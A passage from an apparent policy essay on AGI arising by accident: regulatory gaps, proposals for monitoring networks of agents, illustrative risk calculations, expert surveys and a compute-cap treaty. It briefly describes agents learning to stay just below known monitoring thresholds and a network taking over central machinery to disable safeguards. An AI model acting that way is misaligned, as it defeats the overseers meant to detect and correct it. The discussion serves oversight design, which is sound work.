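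The SAFE AI Act was still a draft in early December. Its three sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties for "frontier labs", and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They don't give a threshold for what counts as a frontier lab. According to Transformer, the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability may suit accidental development better than a duty to look for AGI, because a firm can worry about lawsuits even if it has never heard of AGI. But liability would have to apply to firms that nobody thinks of as frontier labs, and none of the three proposals was law yet.

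### Who falls outside

| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm trains a strong model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Outside, unless the Commission designates the model | Outside | Outside |
| A firm adds 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to an open model that took 2 × 10²⁶ | Publisher inside, firm outside | Publisher inside, firm outside | Firm perhaps inside, but free of the main duties |
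| Agents from 100 companies form a general network | Rules reach only the models underneath | Rules reach only the models underneath | Rules reach only the models underneath |

DeepSeek-V3 is a real example of the strong model in the table. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3, yet DeepSeek reported better scores for its own model on most tests. Under the European rule, the Commission presumes systemic risk only for Meta's model, the weaker of the two.

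A firm that adapts an open model escapes regulation for a different reason under each law. The Commission's guidelines treat it as the developer of a new model only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The firm in the table's example would have to do about 100,000 times as much training to reach that threshold. California's law applies to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, 10²⁶ operations. The federal bill is less clear because it adds the original training to any the firm does later. But a firm that hasn't spent $1 billion on AI would avoid the framework and the audit anyway.

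All of these thresholds count only training, so the firm could also add a memory, tools and a loop like Huang and Yang's without raising the total. The FRONTIER Act could have required the developers it covered to assess a model again after "adding a new feature", but it would not have applied to a customer who added the feature to a downloaded copy.

The network is the hardest case. Its members may all rent models from a laboratory that complies with every law and has tested those models well. But nobody trained the network, so no one has a duty to report that it exists.

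### Watching a network of agents

Gharbawi expects general ability in a network to be hard to detect early, because it may develop a little at a time and tests of individual agents would miss it. Testers could examine groups of agents instead, but the number of possible groups grows so quickly that they would need some way of choosing which to test. Thirty agents can form more than a billion groups (2³⁰ − 1).

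Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring records of which agents work together. Software would map agents as points and their exchanges as links, then search for clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core". The warning sign would be a sudden jump in the problems a cluster can solve, especially if it was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. If the four agents in the earlier example wrote twice as many financial reports, they would interact more without broadening their work. It would be more worrying if they began to succeed at new kinds of work.

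Methods for finding such clusters come from research on human social networks, and Tomašev and colleagues say they may need extending. An owner can delete an agent, restart it or run many copies, and agents can create further agents. A monitor could easily mistake one busy agent for fifty, or lose track of a group whose members keep changing. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore give every agent a permanent cryptographic identity in a central directory and record its decisions in a log that nobody can alter. The logs would need to include prompts and tool use as well as results, so that investigators could work out how a group had done something. Monitors would also keep some thresholds secret and change them, because capable agents might learn to stay just below a known limit.

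Companies may resist this, because their agents' prompts would often contain private information.

*Institutional AI* (2026) makes a more modest proposal that needs less private information. It describes a "governance graph", in which each point is an official status, such as fined or suspended, and each link is a permitted change of status. Software observes the agents' behaviour, applies the penalties and logs every change, and a monitor can look up how many violations an agent has committed. This could help against agents that collude or cheat. But becoming general doesn't break any rule, so a patchwork AGI that had behaved well so far would have no violations on record.

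Overseers could also test the network from outside, without anyone's logs, as Li and colleagues did on Moltbook. In a market for agents' work, a regulator could secretly commission jobs in many fields every month and check whether the network was completing a wider range of them. This would cost money, but it could help investigators decide when to start looking. They would still need the records to find out which agents were responsible.

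The more ambitious proposals assume that agents work inside a supervised market. Tomašev and colleagues want this market separated from the open internet, with controlled connections to the outside and several independent bodies with authority to intervene. They acknowledge that these controls would make the market less useful, and that people, or the network itself, might take over the central machinery and disable the safeguards. Agents like OpenClaw's already work on the ordinary internet, and their owners would need a reason to move them into such a market.

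Legal liability might give them one. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which holds a company responsible as a single body for what its employees do together. A court can look up a company's directors and seize its assets. With a loose network of agents, it would first have to decide which agents belonged and then find their owners.

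## How much of the risk comes this way

Nobody has measured the probability of any of the five premises, so no calculation can give the true share of the risk that comes from accidental development. A calculation can still show which guesses affect the result most and which beliefs contradict each other. The probabilities in the worked examples are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

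### The first AGI

Let s be the chance that the first AGI is an accident, a the chance that an accidental first AGI causes a catastrophe, and d the same chance for a deliberate one. The total risk from the first AGI is then

s × a + (1 − s) × d

Suppose that s is 5% and d is 10%. The figure for d is at least familiar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%.

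An event tree can supply a figure for a. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes this as a method that starts from one event and follows what happens as each safeguard works or fails. Here the event is that a firm has built AGI by accident. Suppose there is an even chance that somebody notices in time to add precautions, which makes the system about as safe as a deliberate one. If nobody notices, it causes a catastrophe half the time. Then

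a = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

| First AGI | Chance of coming first | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 5% | 30% | 0.015 |
| Deliberate | 95% | 10% | 0.095 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.110 |

Accidents account for 0.015 of the total risk of 0.110, or about 14%. That is more than their 5% share of arrivals because, in this example, an accidental AGI is three times as dangerous as a deliberate one. Most of the risk still comes from AGI built deliberately.

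The accidental share of the risk depends only on s and the ratio of a to d, so halving both a and d halves the total risk but leaves the share at 14%. If s is 5%, accidents supply half of the risk only when a is 19 times d. Since a can't exceed 100%, d can be at most about 5.3%. If a is 30%, d has to be about 1.6%. Someone who gives accidents a 5% chance of coming first, and a deliberate first AGI a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, therefore can't consistently believe that accidents make up half of the danger from the first AGI.

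| Chance that the first AGI is an accident | Accidental share of the risk, if a is 30% and d is 10% | Highest d at which accidents could supply half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 14% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 43% | 25% |

Someone who shares Byrnes's belief in a cheap method might choose the last row.

Preventing every accidental first AGI would reduce the risk by even less than 14%, because a deliberate developer would presumably build the first one a little later, with its own 10% chance of catastrophe. The total risk would fall from 11% to 10%, a reduction of about one eleventh.

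### Fifty later builders

Only one AGI can be the first, but any number of people might build later ones. If n builders each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If fifty builders each run an independent 1% risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Each builder could still truthfully tell a regulator that its project was 99% safe. The combined risk is about 10% with ten builders and over 99% with 500.

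The formula doesn't depend on what the builders want. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, Bergal worries that a very large number of people could become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. Many of those people might be trying to build it. If 20 of the 50 builders were hobbyists who wanted AGI, the other 30 would give a chance of about 26%.

The weakest assumption here is that the builders' risks are independent. Suppose all fifty builders download the same model, which has a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, each builder has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each builder's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is now only about 2%, because 98% of the time the flaw isn't there. Builders would also learn from each other's mistakes. If the fifth one caused a serious but survivable accident, governments would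 probably restrict the other 45.

Defences built with earlier AI would lower p. The laboratories' systems could, for example, repair software flaws before an accidental AGI could exploit them, or spot an agent copying itself onto strangers' computers. If such defences stopped nine catastrophes in ten, p would fall to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe among fifty independent builders would be about 5%. With 500 builders, that chance would return to 39%, so defences would have to keep improving as the number of builders grew.

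Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can do enough, because some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons. Even where defenders should win in the end, AI may be able to attack critical computer systems before anyone has used AI to secure them all. Bergal considers a case in which safe AGI comes first but can't protect people from unsafe AGI that soon follows. These are good reasons not to assume that p will fall to almost nothing. Still, defenders would have an advantage against an accidental AGI that they lack against a terrorist, since the firm that built it never wanted to attack anyone and would often help to shut it down.

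A later catastrophe matters only if the first AGI hasn't already caused one, which happens 89% of the time in the first example. Combining the two examples gives:

| Assumption about the fifty later builders | Chance that at least one causes a catastrophe | Accidental share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | 39% | 79% |
| Independent, and defences stop nine catastrophes in ten | 5% | 38% |
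| All rely on one model, which may have a flaw | 2% | 26% |

The last column makes accidents look more important than they are, because it rests on the assumptions that none of the fifty aims at AGI and that the laboratories' own later systems add no risk. The accidental share ranges from about a quarter to about four fifths, depending on what one believes about shared flaws and defences, and there is very little evidence on either.

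### What models and surveys can supply

Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities in their fault tree. They treated each event as either true or false because they judged many of the quantities to be highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research, which they called for in their conclusion. They were also unsure how some of the branches fit together. Two gates in their diagram of ways to make an AI's goals safe are labelled "AND/OR?" because it was unclear whether one safety measure would be enough or several would have to work together.

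Adding numbers to their tree still wouldn't show how much of the risk comes from building AGI by accident, because its branches don't separate people who meant to build the initial AI from people who didn't. Someone would have to split each branch according to the builder's aim and estimate both parts.

Researchers have surveyed experts on similar questions, but not on exactly how much of the risk comes from building AGI by accident. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Respondents estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass for a human in conversation came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four experts put the chance above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same answer for all three, so most thought the type of builder mattered,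 but they disagreed about which was the most dangerous. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon AGI will arrive.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) polled people at a conference in January 2011 and got 35 replies. They asked which type of organisation was most likely to develop human-level AI first, and offered industry, academia, the military or government, small groups or individuals, open-source projects, and "other". The first three received the most support. Accident was not a listed option, but one respondent wrote under "other" that a narrow AI project might produce human-level AI by accident. Other suggestions included the finance industry and something bacterial. Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt", and they don't report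 how much probability the accident suggestion received.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a larger survey, which drew 170 replies in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research methods would contribute most to AI that can do most human jobs, when such AI would arrive and how good or bad its effects would be. They didn't ask who would build it or whether the builders would mean to. About a third of respondents thought a completely unknown method might be among the main contributors, which leaves some possibility that such AI would come as a surprise.

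The survey's answers about the effects do put an upper limit on the share of the risk that comes from accidents. On average, respondents gave an 18% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the survey equated with existential catastrophe. If that were the total risk from the first AGI and s were 5%, accidents could account for at most 5 of the 18 points, or 28%, even if every accident ended in catastrophe. The most-cited AI researchers in the sample gave only 8%, which would raise the limit to 63%. People who are less worried about AI overall could therefore attribute a larger share of the risk to accidents, even most of it.

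Two Metaculus forecasting questions address more directly who will come first. In July 2025, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) stood at 76% for a for-profit group, 15% for a government and 1% for "other". By June 2026, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) stood at about 33% for Alphabet (Google's owner), 26% for Anthropic and 22% for OpenAI. The other 19% is for everyone else, many of whom are also trying to build AGI.

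The question doesn't distinguish between accidents and deliberate projects, so 19% isn't an upper limit on s. Alphabet makes most of its money from advertising. If a program that writes Google's advertisements became general, as hairyfigment imagined in 2015, the forecasters who chose Alphabet would be right, though few of them had an accident like that in mind.

The most recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), consulted 272 experts about 24 areas of risk. In 18 of those areas, they gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if the world carries on as usual. Losses of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, a threshold much lower than extinction. The survey classifies risks by the kind of harm, such as weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and concentration of power, and not by what the builder intended.

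None of these surveys included accident as a possible answer. A new survey could, but its results would need careful interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that answers about AGI change substantially with the wording of the question, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. For example, "Could AGI arise by accident?" would probably get higher estimates than "Will a company that isn't trying to build AGI beat Google to it?"

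### Should accidents be a priority?

The best reason to make accidental development a priority is that nobody else is likely to deal with it. A government can invite the heads of the leading laboratories to one meeting, but it can't invite every firm that might add a memory and a set of tools to a downloaded model, and most of those firms wouldn't think the meeting concerned them. There will also be more of these firms as costs fall. Bergal observes that small teams follow closely behind the large organisations and reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop at some level of ability, an advertising firm that had never heard of the agreement could still go past that level.

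However, attention is scarce. A regulator with twenty inspectors has to decide which buildings to send them to, and the deliberate developers are few and easy to find. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject this kind of argument, which they say relies on a "false appearance of scarcity". They argue that work on safe AI doesn't compete with other concerns and may help with many of them. But they are answering people who want to put AI safety aside in favour of something else, not people deciding how to divide effort within it.

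In the first example, halving the danger of an accidental first AGI from 30% to 15% would lower the total risk by 0.75 percentage points, while lowering the danger of a deliberate one from 10% to 9% would lower it by 0.95 points. A small improvement at the laboratories would therefore reduce the total risk more than a large improvement everywhere else, and it is probably easier to achieve. But if fifty independent later builders halved their individual risk from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall from 39% to 22%. No change in how the laboratories handle their own first AGI would achieve that reduction.

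This favours working on the laboratories first. The case for working on everyone else gets stronger as open models approach AGI, but some of the measures needed, such as an international agreement, would take years to prepare.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

Fear of careless outsiders can also make the laboratories more dangerous, because it gives them a reason to hurry. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email from May 2015 in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI later that year. Altman was worried about a rival, not an accident, but anyone who expects a trading firm to stumble on AGI can reason in the same way and conclude that careful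 people should build it first.

In the first example, the total risk is 11%. If the laboratories could rule out an accidental first AGI by moving faster, the total would equal d, so hurrying would help only if it raised d by less than one percentage point. If skipped tests and tired staff raised d from 10% to 12%, the total risk would be higher than it is now. Hurrying also does little about later builders, and may help them, since they learn from whatever the laboratories publish or sell.

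The argument for hurrying is stronger if accidental AGI is both likely and close, but in that case a laboratory could do more good by warning everyone than by quietly trying to finish first.

### Safety education

Barrett and Baum suggest that encouraging safety research might work relatively well on developers who would otherwise make no attempt at safety, if it reaches them before the AI starts to improve itself. Encouragement also needs no new institution, because a colleague or a customer can provide it. They add that this informality can also make it less effective than a rule.

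*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Those who knew the least were the least worried. This doesn't show that teaching them would change their minds, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. But if many AI researchers haven't come across these ideas, the managers of a spam company almost certainly haven't either.

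A course on AGI attracts people who are already interested in AGI, so a trading firm would be more likely to see a warning from its supplier. When a customer gives an agent long-term memory or permission to spend money, the laboratory renting out the model could explain that its safety tests no longer cover the result. But customers ignore a lot of warnings, and they will soon ignore one that appears thousands of times before anything goes wrong.

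Education might also backfire. A firm that learns its agent is close to AGI may decide that AGI could be profitable and pursue it deliberately. It would then know somewhat more about the danger but also have a new reason to hurry.

### Publishing less

If later builders depend on the laboratories' results, the laboratories could publish fewer of them. Bergal suggests investing in secrecy and information security, but doubts that the large organisations could keep their software from a determined, well-funded thief. Machine learning also has a strong tradition of openness, and a laboratory that breaks with it may find it harder to recruit.

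OpenAI's founders discussed this early on. Willison (2024) quotes a 2016 email in which co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that if AI improved itself very quickly and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Elon Musk replied "Yup" in agreement, according to OpenAI.

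The reasoning is sound but incomplete. It also suits a company that wants to keep valuable methods from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell which motive the company has. Secrecy also creates safety problems, because independent researchers can't find the faults in a method they have never seen, and a firm that rediscovers the method won't learn what went wrong the first time.

Independent boards could decide what is safe to publish, so that companies don't judge their own work. Barrett and Baum compare such boards to the system by which the US health department reviews risky biological research before funding it. They note that a board may misjudge the danger, has no authority in other countries without a treaty, and can't review a project it doesn't know about. They also expect boards to work less well on networks of AIs, which could emerge from infrastructure that people already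 rely on. Accidental development poses a further problem, because a board would rarely hear from an advertising firm that was about to use a dangerous method. Such a firm pays for its own research and doesn't apply for grants.

### Limits on chips and research

A limit on computing power is attractive because, unlike the other policies, it applies whatever the builder wants. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a more detailed proposal, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that aimed to halt progress before anyone built superintelligence, or an AGI able to automate AI research. The halt might last for decades.

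| Activity | Rule in the proposed agreement |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed |
| Owning more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
| Research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect | Banned |

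The agreement's upper threshold is a tenth of the European Union's, and training above it would be banned, which is not the case under the European rules. A firm that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would normally avoid the main duties under existing law, but this agreement would prohibit the training whether or not the firm was trying to build AGI.

The limit on chips supports the limit on training. An H100, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If sixteen of them ran at half that speed, reaching the upper threshold would take

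10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

But better methods would undermine this. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After four years it would have fallen 81-fold, so the same sixteen chips could do the same work in about 18 days. Eventually home computers might be enough. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which they think is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research. They admit that the agreement would not withstand a completely different method that needed far less computation, which is the kind Byrnes expects.

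The agreement has two gaps that matter especially for accidental development. It deliberately allows narrow systems, such as software for self-driving cars, and an accidental AGI would start out looking like one of these. The larger gap is open models. Adding 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP of training to a downloaded model needs no approval, and sixteen chips could do it in less than a day. The agreement therefore works only if the models people can already download are still far from AGI. Scher and colleagues similarly insist on stopping before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be far more intrusive. In 2025 they thought the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but open models have improved a good deal since then.

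Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers, but they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few executives would concentrate power even more. That argument is persuasive only if one expects superintelligence to arrive soon without the agreement. A 1.5-point risk from a first AGI built by accident would be a weak reason to accept decades of inspections. The main reason for the agreement is the risk from laboratories building superintelligence on purpose, though the agreement would also limit accidents.

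### Concentrating on a few laboratories

The remaining option is to control accidental development through the companies that make it possible. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged developers of general-purpose AI to be among those most responsible for addressing its risks, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users to be among the most vulnerable. An advertising firm that rents a model is a user in this sense, and it may be reasonable to expect the model's supplier to understand the dangers better than the firm does.

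A supplier that rents out a model could watch for agents that begin to do work unrelated to the customer's business. A company that publishes open weights has to act before release. It could spend a few weeks and a modest budget trying to make the model more general, using the kinds of training, memory and tools that users are likely to add. If the attempt came close to AGI, the company would have a good reason to keep the weights private. This test would cost much less than inspecting every firm that might download the model.

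The objection is that one publisher's caution doesn't stop others from publishing. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A laboratory that withholds its weights may gain even less time, since a competitor with an equally capable model could publish its weights the following week.
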